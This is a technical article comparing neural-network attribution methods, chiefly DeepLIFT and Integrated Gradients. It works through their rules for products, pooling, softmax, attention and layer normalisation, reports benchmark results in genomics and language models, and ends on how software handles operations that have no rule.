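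One score per feature cannot meet all these conditions unless the model is linear. In the saturated network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ at (1, 1), removing either feature alone changes nothing, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues proved that each method they studied satisfies Sensitivity-n for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly on the task.

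They therefore measured how nearly each method satisfies it. For a given input and $n$, they drew 100 random subsets of features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual changes in output. They let $n$ range from 1 to about 80% of the features and averaged the results over 1,000 inputs per dataset. The tests covered:

- fully connected and convolutional classifiers of MNIST digits, each with four different nonlinearities
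- a convolutional classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10)
- Inception V3, a much larger image classifier
- two models that judge whether a film review is positive, one fully connected and one an LSTM, a recurrent network that multiplies activations together

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did about equally well on most of these, especially on the simpler models. Ancona and colleagues concluded that DeepLIFT is usually a good approximation of Integrated Gradients and is faster to compute. The LSTM was the exception, because the Rescale rule cannot handle multiplication.

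However, the test compares each method with changes in the output, not the two methods with each other feature by feature. Two sets of scores can correlate equally well with the output and still differ. The fully connected review model also adds little evidence about depth, because it has a single hidden layer of ReLUs and the two methods must therefore agree on its logit. Every method in the study did about equally well on it, including gradient-times-input, which the researchers took as a sign that the model is almost linear.

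Layer-wise relevance propagation, which uses $f(z)/z$ where DeepLIFT uses a ratio of differences, failed on the networks with sigmoids. A sigmoid outputs about 0.5 for an input of 0.01, so $f(z)/z$ is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. DeepLIFT subtracts the reference values first, so its ratio is always an average of the sigmoid's slopes and cannot exceed 0.25 either.

### Scores for hidden units

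Both methods can also score the units inside a network. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) adapts Integrated Gradients to hidden units. The method moves the input from the reference to its actual value in steps. At each step it multiplies the gradient with respect to a hidden unit by the change in that unit, then adds up the products.

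They tested it on the MNIST classifier from the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, with a black image as the reference. In each of the two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of units that differed most from their reference values and reset them to those values. They then compared the actual change in the logit of the top class, relative to the average logit, with the change predicted from the units' scores.

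| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Run time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 |
| Integrated Gradients, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,083 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale everywhere | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
| DeepLIFT, default setting | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |
| Gradient times difference-from-reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |

Rescale and Integrated Gradients had almost the same error, but so did the plain gradient multiplied by the difference-from-reference. Averaging slopes evidently made little difference in this network, so agreement was easy. It was even easier at the second convolutional layer, because only one layer of ReLUs separates it from the logits. Rescale and Integrated Gradients would agree exactly there if the hidden units moved in a straight line, but they generally don't, even when the input does.

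The default setting, which uses RevealCancel on fully connected layers, cut the error in the second layer by more than 40%. Claims that DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients therefore apply only to the Rescale rule. RevealCancel is designed to differ from Integrated Gradients, and in this experiment it predicted the effect of resetting units better.

### Heatmaps that ignore the last layers

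Randomizing a classifier's last layers should change the explanation of its output. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested this for methods that modify backpropagation, including DeepLIFT, several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Guided Backpropagation. They used a small CIFAR-10 network and two large image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with 200 images for each dataset. DeepLIFT was the only one of these methods that passed.

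The methods that failed also gave almost identical heatmaps for the correct class and for a randomly chosen one. For many of them, the reason is that they pass only positive quantities backwards. Each layer then multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries, and in a long product of such matrices the columns come to point in the same direction. Repeated multiplication by one small matrix shows the effect:

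$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^3 = \begin{pmatrix} 14 & 13 \\ 13 & 14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine similarity of the two columns, which is 1 when they point the same way, rises from 0.8 to 0.976 and then to 0.997. After many layers, the product turns almost any signal from the output into the same pattern over the pixels, and only the pattern's scale or sign can change. Negative entries can prevent this. The columns of

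$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

are perpendicular, and they remain so in every power of the matrix.

The version of DeepLIFT that tracks positive and negative contributions separately lets them mix in linear layers, because a negative contribution that passes through a negative weight is added to the positive total. Sixt and colleagues built a version without this mixing, and its signals converged on a single pattern about as fast as those of the worst methods.

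Gradients keep the signs of the weights and do not converge in this way, so Integrated Gradients does not have the problem either. In this respect DeepLIFT behaves like a gradient method. But the check shows only that the heatmap depends on the later layers, not whether the scores match those of Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT's scores for $g$ also depend on the last layer.

### Recent comparisons in genomics

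Two recent studies of genomic models got different results. In *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, Reynolds and Pan (2025) trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants, using data from about 300,000 people in the UK Biobank. For the reference input, they set every variant to its most common genotype.

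To measure recall, they added 400 artificial variants with known effects and counted how many ranked among the top 1% by score. To measure precision, they added a shuffled, uninformative copy of every real variant and checked how many copies ranked highly. They also trained ten networks and measured how much each variant's score varied across the networks, relative to its mean.

| Measure, without smoothing | DeepLIFT | Integrated Gradients | Gradient alone |
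|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, dominant effects | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| Recall, recessive effects | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Recall, interacting pairs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Precision in the top 1% | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.916 |
| Median variation between networks | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.383 |

The precision of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients differed by no more than 0.001 at each of six cut-offs. Such close agreement isn't guaranteed in a network with three hidden layers, but one would expect it if few ReLUs on the same path switch on or off between the reference and the input.

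Both methods did worse than the plain gradient, probably because both give a variant a score of zero in everyone who has the reference genotype. Only 10% to 14% of people carried the artificial dominant variants, so averaging over everyone shrinks those variants' scores. When Reynolds and Pan added random noise to the genotypes and averaged the results, almost no genotype exactly matched the reference, and recall for dominant variants rose to 0.99 under both methods.

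Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, found much less agreement. They studied three large models pretrained on DNA: DNABERT-2, a transformer; HyenaDNA, which is based on long convolutions; and Nucleotide Transformer v3, a hybrid. They used five attribution methods to explain each model's predictions of where five proteins bind to DNA, then compared the methods by the absolute size of their scores.

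DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients overlapped more than any other pair of methods in their 20 highest-scoring positions, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.494. Jaccard similarity is the number of positions that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in either. If two lists of 20 share $k$ positions, the similarity is $k/(40-k)$, so 0.494 corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20. The researchers understate this overlap when they describe it as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions.

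Agreement was weaker across the whole sequence. The highest average rank correlation for any pair of methods was 0.373, and it was between two other methods. So DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients often agree on the main peak but rank the remaining positions quite differently.

Zhou and colleagues also masked positions one by one, from the highest score down, and tracked the model's prediction. A faster drop means the scores better identified the positions the model relies on. On Nucleotide Transformer v3, Integrated Gradients gave the best results for most of the five proteins. In the example they plot, for the protein CTCF, DeepLIFT produced one of the two slowest drops. The Rescale rule doesn't cover some operations in models of this kind, such as attention, so some of the gap may come from missing rules and some from stacked nonlinearities.

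Their study also measured how well the scores located known binding motifs. Han and Kim (2026) warn in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* against comparing such results between proteins without correcting for chance. Across 268 proteins, the overlap expected by chance ranged from 0.0118 to 0.0427, depending only on the lengths of the motif and the sequence. This problem does not change the overlap between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients.

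DeepLIFT also did worse on text classifiers. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) removed the highest-scoring words to see how far the prediction fell, and kept only those words to see how close the prediction stayed to the original. On all four datasets, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, a method that samples gradients at random points, did worst on both tests.

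### What each method costs

DeepLIFT explains one input against one reference with a forward pass on each and a single backward pass. Integrated Gradients needs a forward and a backward pass at each integration point, and it usually uses 20 to 300 points. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation model.

Run times differ by less than these counts do, because a graphics processor can handle many points at once. In the experiment on hidden units, going from 10 to 100 steps only doubled the time. Integrated Gradients took about 40 to 80 times as long as Rescale, though Shrikumar and colleagues note that better batching would have narrowed the gap. In the study of text classifiers, DeepLIFT took 0.0456 seconds per text on one dataset. It generally needed about a tenth of the computation of Integrated Gradients with 300 steps.

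The difference matters more when a user averages scores over many references, as is common for DNA. With 20 shuffled copies of a sequence as references, DeepLIFT needs 20 backward passes, while Integrated Gradients needs 400 with 20 points per reference and 6,000 with 300. For 10,000 sequences, DeepLIFT needs 200,000 passes and Integrated Gradients needs 4 million to 60 million.

DeepSHAP relies on this advantage. It combines DeepLIFT-style propagation with a whole distribution of references, as the review *Deep Learning for Deciphering the Plant Cis-Regulatory Code* explains. Gradient SHAP instead reduces computation by randomly sampling references and points on the paths rather than covering every path, so its scores contain random error and add up only approximately.

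Using the average of the references as a single reference takes less computation. *Multimodal deep learning enhances genomic risk prediction for cardiometabolic diseases* applies DeepLIFT this way, with the mean value of each genetic variant as the reference. The researchers chose DeepLIFT because it was efficient and needed much less memory than SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

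In a nonlinear network, however, scoring against the average reference can give a different result from averaging the scores over all the references. Take $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ at $x = 1$, with references of −2 and 2. The scores are 1 and −1, which average to 0, but the score is 1 against the average reference of 0. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both give these scores, because a complete method must assign the whole change in output to the only feature.

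For a network with one hidden layer, the extra computation of Integrated Gradients has no benefit when the user explains the logit. For deeper networks, a user can run both methods on a sample of inputs and compare the scores before relying on DeepLIFT for the rest. Zhou and colleagues recommend a stricter check, with at least three methods of different kinds and a published measure of how well they agree.

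## What rules do multiplication, pooling, softmax and attention need?

DeepLIFT's linear rule covers weighted sums, and its Rescale rule covers nonlinearities with one input. Networks also multiply units together, pick the largest of several values and divide by totals. Several inputs can change at once in these operations, and completeness fixes only the sum of their contributions. A rule can usually get the sum right, but its designer still has to choose how to divide it among the inputs. For softmax, three plausible rules credit different inputs.

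### Why the original rules stop at one input

If $y = f(x)$, only $x$ can have changed $y$, so it gets the whole change. In a weighted sum, each input has the same effect whatever the others do. A product has neither property. If $y = ab$, and a superscript 0 marks reference values, then

$$\Delta y = b^0\,\Delta a + a^0\,\Delta b + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

The first two terms are the effects of changing $a$ alone and $b$ alone. The last term, the interaction, is nonzero only when both change.

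Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT loses completeness on products, using the function

$$h(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

They give no numbers, but the input (3, 2) with a reference of (0, 0) makes the failure easy to see. Both factors rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4. The Rescale multipliers are 2/3 for the first ReLU and 1 for the second. Suppose the software uses the plain gradient at the product, which for each factor is the current value of the other, here 2. The scores are then

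$$C_{x_1} = 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 2 = 4, \qquad C_{x_2} = 2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$$

They add up to 8, twice the true change. In general, the plain gradient gives $b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b$, which counts the interaction twice. The gradient at the reference leaves it out. Both are exact if only one factor changes.

Averaging the two gradients counts the interaction once and gives each factor half of it. Each feature then scores 2, and the total is correct.

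Integrated Gradients also gets the total right but divides it differently. On the straight path, $x_1 = 3\alpha$ and $x_2 = 2\alpha$, and the first factor stays at 0 until $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{3}$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{x_1} = 3\int_{1/3}^{1} 2\alpha\,d\alpha = \tfrac{8}{3}, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{x_2} = 2\int_{1/3}^{1} (3\alpha - 1)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{4}{3}$$

The second factor is already positive when the first begins to rise, so each step in $x_1$ counts for more.

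| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT, plain gradient at the product | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| DeepLIFT, interaction split equally | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8/3 | 4/3 | 4 |

### Splitting the interaction equally

DeepExplainer, the part of the SHAP software that extends DeepLIFT, uses the equal split. SHAP's *deep_tf.py* contains a general rule for an operation $f(a, b)$ whose inputs both vary:

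$$C_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(a, b) - f(a^0, b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(a, b^0) - f(a^0, b^0)\big]$$

The formula for $C_b$ swaps the roles of the inputs. This is the Shapley value for two players, which RevealCancel applies to its two groups. The terms for the mixed cases cancel when one adds $C_a$ and $C_b$, which leaves $f(a,b) - f(a^0,b^0)$, so the rule is complete. For a product it simplifies to

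$$C_a = \Delta a \cdot \frac{b + b^0}{2}, \qquad C_b = \Delta b \cdot \frac{a + a^0}{2}$$

Each factor's multiplier is the average of the other factor's two values.

The same idea works for matrices. Let $Y = AB$, and write $\bar{A} = \tfrac{1}{2}(A + A^0)$ and $\bar{B} = \tfrac{1}{2}(B + B^0)$. Then

$$\Delta A\,\bar{B} + \bar{A}\,\Delta B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A - A^0)(B + B^0) + (A + A^0)(B - B^0)\big] = AB - A^0B^0 = \Delta Y$$

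When one multiplies out the brackets, the terms $AB^0$ and $A^0B$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The proof never changes the order of two matrices, so it holds although matrix multiplication does not commute. If $M$ holds the multipliers arriving at $Y$, the backward pass computes

$$M_A = M\,\bar{B}^{\mathsf T}, \qquad M_B = \bar{A}^{\mathsf T} M$$

These are the formulas of ordinary backpropagation with averages in place of current values. Captum implements them for matrix products where both operands vary.

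When three factors are multiplied, their scores can depend on how the factors are grouped. An earlier section showed that for $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), equal splits in the order $(x_1x_2)x_3$ give 6, 6 and 12. Kakati and Puhan (2026), in *MambaLIFT*, avoid the grouping by treating the triple product as one operation. Each factor gets the whole effect of changing it alone, half of each two-way interaction it takes part in, and a third of the three-way interaction. With a reference of zeros, only the three-way term remains, so each factor scores 8. Kakati and Puhan prove that their rule equals both the three-player Shapley value and the average over the three possible groupings. The rule removes the dependence on grouping only if the software detects the triple product. If the software handles it as two separate multiplications, the scores will still be 6, 6 and 12 in some order.

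### Picking the largest value

Max pooling passes on the largest value in a window and discards the rest. Ordinary backpropagation gives all the credit to the position that currently has the largest value. This is exact if the reference is the same everywhere in the window, but it fails if the reference varies, as it does for shuffled DNA. Suppose a window is (0, 2) in the reference and (3, 1) in the input. The output rises from 2 to 3, but the first value rises from 0 to 3, so ordinary backpropagation gives it a score of 3 instead of 1.

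Captum and SHAP use a rule that depends on the direction of the change:

- If the maximum rises, the position that is largest in the actual input gets the whole change.
- If the maximum falls, the position that was largest in the reference gets the whole change.

In the example, the first position gets 1. If the window instead goes from (0, 2) to (1, 0), the maximum falls from 2 to 1, and the second position gets −1.

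The rule never divides by zero. If the maximum rises, the winner now exceeds every reference value in the window, including its own, so it has risen by at least as much as the output. The same argument with the signs reversed applies when the maximum falls. The multiplier therefore lies between 0 and 1.

The pooling rule gives all the credit to one position, but credit can also be divided among several. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) told volunteers a story in which three men earn money according to the best score among them. The men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, so they earn $5. The pooling rule would give the first man all of it. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two men could have secured $4, which they split, and only the first adds the last dollar. Lundberg and Lee report that people's answers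 agreed much better with Shapley values than with the scores of DeepLIFT or LIME, another attribution method. They also give an algorithm that computes Shapley values for a maximum of $M$ inputs in on the order of $M^2$ steps, but kundajelab notes that it does not scale well, and DeepExplainer uses the faster pooling rule.

Captum's source code contains both kinds of division. It applies the symmetric two-input rule to an elementwise maximum of two units, so inputs of 5 and 4 with references of 0 score 3 and 2. A max-pooling window with the same values gives 5 and 0. The scores for the minimum function from the section on RevealCancel also depend on how it is written. At (5, 3), $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ gives scores of 0 and 3 under Rescale, while a single minimum operation gives 1.5 and 1.5. A programmer's choice of function can therefore change the scores even when the software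 supports every operation and the scores add up to the correct total.

### Shapley values one operation at a time

Lundberg and Lee turned this approach into a general method, Deep SHAP (now usually written DeepSHAP). For each small component of a network, it computes the Shapley values of the component's inputs and converts them into multipliers. It then combines the multipliers using DeepLIFT's chain rule. For linear steps and one-input nonlinearities, this gives the linear and Rescale rules. For other components, it provides rules that the original method lacked.

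Computing exact Shapley values for every component does not guarantee exact Shapley values for the whole network. The network $g$ from the section on equivalent networks contains only weighted sums and ReLUs, for which the local Shapley values are exact. For the input (3, 1) and the reference (0, 0), DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT both give attributions of 2 and −1, but the network's Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) accordingly classes both methods as biased estimators.

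Lundberg and Lee compared the input with a single reference, the average of the data. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, showed that one should instead compute the scores $\phi_i(x, x')$ for each reference $x'$ in a set $D$ and average them:

$$\phi_i(x) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x' \in D} \phi_i(x, x')$$

Their proof uses the fact that a Shapley value is a weighted sum of outputs for mixed inputs, which take some features from $x$ and the rest from $x'$. Averaging those outputs over the references before taking the weighted sum gives the same result as averaging afterwards. The scores then add up to the output on $x$ minus the average output on the references. The proof concerns exact Shapley values, but DeepSHAP averages an approximation for each reference, so using more references does not remove its bias.

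Averaging over many references helps with dark pixels, which get little credit under a black reference. On a classifier of small photographs, Chen and colleagues found that averaging over 1,000 random training images gave credit to dark regions that looked relevant. Comments in SHAP's code suggest that 100 references give a good estimate of the expected values and 1,000 a very good one.

The choice of references also changes what the scores explain. In their later paper, Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of dying within 15 years. When the references were drawn from the general population, his age and sex accounted for much of the prediction. When they were other older men, sex had no effect, age had less, and physical activity had more.

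That paper also extends the chain rule to whole models. In one simulation, a fraud score and a credit score feed a bank's decision-tree model. The bank computes exact Shapley values for its inputs and sends each score's share back to the company that produced the score. That company divides the share among its features without revealing its model. The final scores add up as long as each model in the chain is explained with a complete method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee implementation invariance.

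### Should a gate get any credit?

Recurrent networks such as LSTMs multiply signals by gates, which are units with values between 0 and 1 that control how much of a signal gets through. Arras et al. and Poerner et al. treat the gate as a weight and assign all the credit to the signal, according to kundajelab. DeepExplainer's symmetric rule gives some of the credit to the gate.

If a gate opens from 0.5 to 0.9 while the signal it multiplies rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1.8. The symmetric rule multiplies each input's change by the average of the other input's two values, so the signal gets 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 and the gate gets 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Treating the gate as a fixed weight of 0.9 gives the signal the full 1.8. Under both rules, the scores add up to the change in output.

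Now suppose the signal is 2 in both runs and only the gate changes, from 0.5 to 0.9. The output rises from 1 to 1.8, and the symmetric rule gives the gate all of the 0.8. If the gate is treated as a fixed weight, the signal gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, and no score accounts for the 0.8. Treating gates as weights therefore gives scores that add up to the change in output only when the signal is 0 in the reference run or the gate does not change.

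Treating the gate as fixed gives a word no credit for its effect through the gate, even when the word matters mainly because it opens or closes that gate. One defence is that the signal carries the content and the gate only scales it. Poerner and colleagues found DeepLIFT with fixed gates among the most effective methods in their tests on language tasks, but they did not test DeepExplainer's rule, so their results do not show which rule is better. kundajelab recommends DeepExplainer for networks with such multiplications because it preserves the sum.

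### Three answers for one softmax

Softmax probabilities add up to 1, so raising one logit lowers every other probability. Explaining a classifier's logits, as recommended earlier, avoids a softmax at the output but does not help with a softmax inside the network.

Take two logits that start at (0, 0) in the reference and reach $(\ln 3, \ln 2)$ on the actual input. The target is the first probability:

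$$p_1 = \frac{e^{c_1}}{e^{c_1} + e^{c_2}}, \qquad p_1^0 = \frac{1}{1 + 1} = 0.5, \qquad p_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2} = 0.6$$

The change to explain is 0.1. The rules below come from the source code of Captum and SHAP, but neither contains this example, and the scores are calculated by hand.

When a model uses PyTorch's softmax module, Captum treats each probability as if it depended only on its own logit. The multiplier from $c_1$ to $p_1$ is therefore $0.1/\ln 3$, which gives $c_1$ a score of 0.1. Because $c_2$ is treated as having no effect on $p_1$, its score is 0.

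One can also split softmax into exponentials, a sum and a division. The exponentials $e_1$ and $e_2$ rise from 1 to 3 and from 1 to 2, and their sum $S$ rises from 2 to 5. The symmetric rule for the division $e_1/S$ gives

$$C_{e_1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{1}{5} + \tfrac{3}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big] = 0.7, \qquad C_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\tfrac{3}{5} - \tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{5} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big] = -0.6$$

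The sum rose by 3, with 2 from $e_1$ and 1 from $e_2$, so its contribution splits into −0.4 for $e_1$ and −0.2 for $e_2$. The scores are 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 for $c_1$ and −0.2 for $c_2$.

Practical code first subtracts the largest logit from all of them, because exponentials of large numbers overflow. This does not change the probabilities. In the example, the shifted logits are $(0, \ln 2 - \ln 3)$ on the actual input and $(0, 0)$ on the reference, so the exponentials are $(1, \tfrac{2}{3})$ and $(1, 1)$. The first exponential is the same on both inputs, so the first logit scores 0 and the second scores 0.1. Captum uses this version when a model calls softmax as a function instead of a module.

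| How the rule treats softmax | Score for $c_1$ | Score for $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Each probability depends only on its own logit | 0.1 | 0 |
| Exponentials, sum and division | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| The same, after subtracting the largest logit | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.271 | −0.171 |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.258 | −0.158 |

Every row adds up to 0.1, but the positive score for $c_2$ in the third row has the wrong sign, because $c_2$ rose and a rise in $c_2$ can only lower $p_1$. SHAP's code subtracts the maximum, although a comment above that code says that the function does not do this and that it "might mess up the attributions".

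Both of Captum's versions can also lose completeness. If the logits go from (0, 0) to $(0, \ln 2)$, $p_1$ falls from 1/2 to 1/3, entirely because of $c_2$, but the module version gives both logits a score of 0. If they go from (0, 0) to $(\ln 3, 0)$, $p_1$ rises to 3/4, but the function version gives both logits a score of 0, because the rule assigns the change to the shifted second logit and then multiplies by the change in the original second logit, which is 0.

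The error in the function version comes from subtracting the maximum logit. Each shifted logit depends on its own logit and on the maximum, but the rule doesn't treat the maximum as a separate input. Assigning the maximum's share to the logit that supplied it, as in max pooling, corrects the scores in both examples. The scores for $(\ln 3, \ln 2)$ become 0.271 and −0.171, the same as for Integrated Gradients.

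There is a further argument for those numbers. Adding the same amount to both logits changes nothing, so a rule can reasonably be required to give such a common shift no credit. The two multipliers must then be $m$ and $-m$, and completeness leaves only one possibility:

$$m = \frac{0.1}{\ln 3 - \ln 2} \approx 0.247$$

For more than two logits, a rule with this property follows from $\ln p_i = c_i - \ln Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of the exponentials. Let $L_i = \Delta p_i / \Delta \ln p_i$, using $p_i$ if it has not changed. Since the changes in the probabilities add up to 0,

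$$\Delta p_i = L_i\Big(\Delta c_i - \frac{\sum_j L_j\,\Delta c_j}{\sum_j L_j}\Big)$$

The rule subtracts a weighted average of the changes in all the logits, so a shift common to all of them cancels. It is complete, and it approaches the ordinary softmax gradient as the changes shrink to 0.

### Attention needs all of these rules

In a transformer, an attention layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position in a text. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of positions. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights, which the layer uses to average the values. In both multiplications, queries by keys and weights by values, both factors vary with the input.

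Suppose a position attends to two others, with the scores from the softmax example, so the weights go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). Each value is a single number, and the values go from (0, 0) to (10, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 6. The rule for matrix products assigns 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 to the first value and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the change in its weight. This 0.5 then passes back through the softmax to the two attention scores. The module rule gives them 0.5 and 0, the split without a shift gives 1.5 and −1, and the shifted split gives 0 and 0.5. The differences between these rules then carry over to the scores of the queries, the keys and the layers before them.

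The cases in which Captum's softmax rules lose completeness are also likely to occur in attention. If the reference masks only a few words, the unmasked words keep the same queries and keys in the first layer, so the scores between them do not change. Their attention weights can still change, because the softmax normalizes over the scores of all the words, including the masked ones.

A simpler option is to hold the attention weights fixed, as *HiLRP* (2026) does in a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for vision transformers. In the example, the first value would get the full 6. This option treats attention weights like the fixed gates of a recurrent network, so it gives words no credit for directing attention. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a passage names a playwright and a composer, and the question asks about "the author of the play".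 The names supply the possible answers, but the phrase determines which one the model should use.

### Layer normalisation

Transformers also use layer normalisation, which standardises the values at each position using their mean and variance. Unlike batch normalisation, it recomputes the mean and variance for every input, so it is not linear, and each output depends on all the values at that position.

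Kakati and Puhan break normalization into steps. Subtracting the mean is linear. The variance is an average of squares, and its reciprocal square root $r$ is a function of one input. The last step multiplies each centred value by $r$, so it needs the symmetric product rule. They prove that the combined rule is complete and approaches the ordinary gradient for small changes.

Consider­ing only two values, without the learned scale or the small constant that prevents division by zero, suppose the values go from (1, −1) to (3, −3). The mean stays at 0, and $r$ falls from 1 to 1/3. The normalised values are (1, −1) in both runs, so there is no change to explain.

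For the first output, the product rule gives the centred value a score of $2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{4}{3}$ and gives $r$ a score of $-\tfrac{4}{3}$. Both values contributed equally to the rise in variance, so each receives half of $r$'s score, $-\tfrac{2}{3}$. This brings the centred values' scores to $\tfrac{2}{3}$ and $-\tfrac{2}{3}$. Dividing these by the values' changes, 2 and −2, gives both a multiplier of $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The step that subtracts the mean removes the part that the multipliers share. Because they are equal, nothing remains, and both original values score 0.

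If we instead fix $r$ at its actual value of 1/3, each original value scores $\tfrac{1}{3}$, so the scores total $\tfrac{2}{3}$ even though the output did not change.

### DeepLIFT-type rules on recent models

Liang and colleagues applied such rules to the language model Qwen3-8B in a method called DeltaTrace. It keeps the model's response fixed and compares two runs, one with the original prompt and one with an end-of-text token in place of each word to be explained. It then divides the change in the response's log-probability among those words. For attention, it uses average weights and average values. Its softmax rule subtracts a weighted average whose weights depend on both runs. DeltaTrace takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text.

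They tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. One measure, RISE, shows how well the scores identify the words whose deletion makes the response less likely. Lower values are better. DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On mathematical problems it scored 0.232, against 0.349 for FlashTrace, an existing method for tracing long responses. FlashTrace did better on the three tasks that require several keys at once, scoring 0.352 against DeltaTrace's 0.429 with eight keys.

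DeltaTrace is designed to explain the effect of deleting words, so a deletion test suits it. A different kind of test checked whether the highest-scoring words included the sentences that contained the answer. Across six tasks, DeltaTrace found 6 to 24 percentage points more of this evidence than FlashTrace. These comparisons support the method as a whole but do not show how much its rules for products or softmax contribute.

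The other model Liang and colleagues tested, Qwen3.5-9B, combines attention with a recurrent memory. Words update the memory through several gates, and there is again more than one complete way to divide the credit. Liang and colleagues calculate one division from the original run and another from the reference run, then average the two. On this model, DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

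Kakati and Puhan's method, MambaLIFT, explains VMamba, an image classifier that replaces attention with a recurrent memory. It averages the scores over four references of random noise. It changes even the rule for convolutions, although the contributions from the original linear rule already added up to the output's change. The new rule increases the contributions that have the same sign as that change, then rescales all of them to restore the total. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a change of 2. Doubling the 3 gives 6 and −1, which add up to 5. Multiplying both by 2/5 gives 2.4 and −0.4, which add up to 2 again.

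The scores added up, within rounding error, on both sizes of VMamba. When the researchers replaced high-scoring pixels with the average colour, MambaLIFT identified influential pixels better than the other methods they tested, including Integrated Gradients with the same references. When they blurred those pixels instead, MambaLIFT did about as well as MambaLRP, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation for these models. Changing how the rules divided interactions changed the heatmaps.

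Kakati and Puhan also changed parts of the network directly and measured the effect on the output. The effects of separate changes were not additive, although the scores were. A component's score therefore does not predict how altering that component would change the output.

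## What happens in software when an operation has no rule?

When a network contains an operation that DeepLIFT software has no rule for, most packages use the ordinary gradient there. This is correct for a linear operation but breaks completeness for a nonlinear one, often without a warning, and the scores can still look plausible.

### Why Integrated Gradients avoids the problem

To compute Integrated Gradients, a program only has to request the gradient of the whole model at a series of points. PyTorch and TensorFlow can differentiate almost any operation, so the program doesn't need to know which ones the model contains. Captum's *FAQ* states that most of the library's methods work with arbitrary operations and lists DeepLIFT among the exceptions. A DeepLIFT program has to find every nonlinear operation and replace its gradient with a multiplier.

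The natural logarithm shows the error that can result when software has no rule for an operation and uses the ordinary gradient instead. Let $y = \ln x$, with a reference of 1 and an input of $e^2$, about 7.39. The output rises from 0 to 2. The Rescale multiplier is 2/6.39, or about 0.313, which gives $x$ the full score of 2. The ordinary gradient at the input is 1/7.39, or about 0.135, which gives $x$ a score of only 0.865. The convergence delta is 0.865 − 2 = −1.135. Integrated Gradients averages $1/x$ along the path, and its score approaches 2 as the number of points grows.

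When Integrated Gradients gives a large delta, the user can add points, as Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* recommends. DeepLIFT has no points to add, so a large delta indicates a missing or faulty rule, a wrong setting or rounding error.

### Three software designs

The original DeepLIFT package rebuilds the entire model from its own layers and supports linear, ReLU, PReLU, sigmoid and softmax activations. A missing layer type is hard to overlook because the user cannot finish building the model without it. Each layer keeps separate multipliers for positive and negative contributions, as RevealCancel requires. kundajelab tested the package with Keras 2.2.4 and TensorFlow 1.14, both from the late 2010s, and recommends checking that a model rebuilt by hand gives the same outputs as the original.

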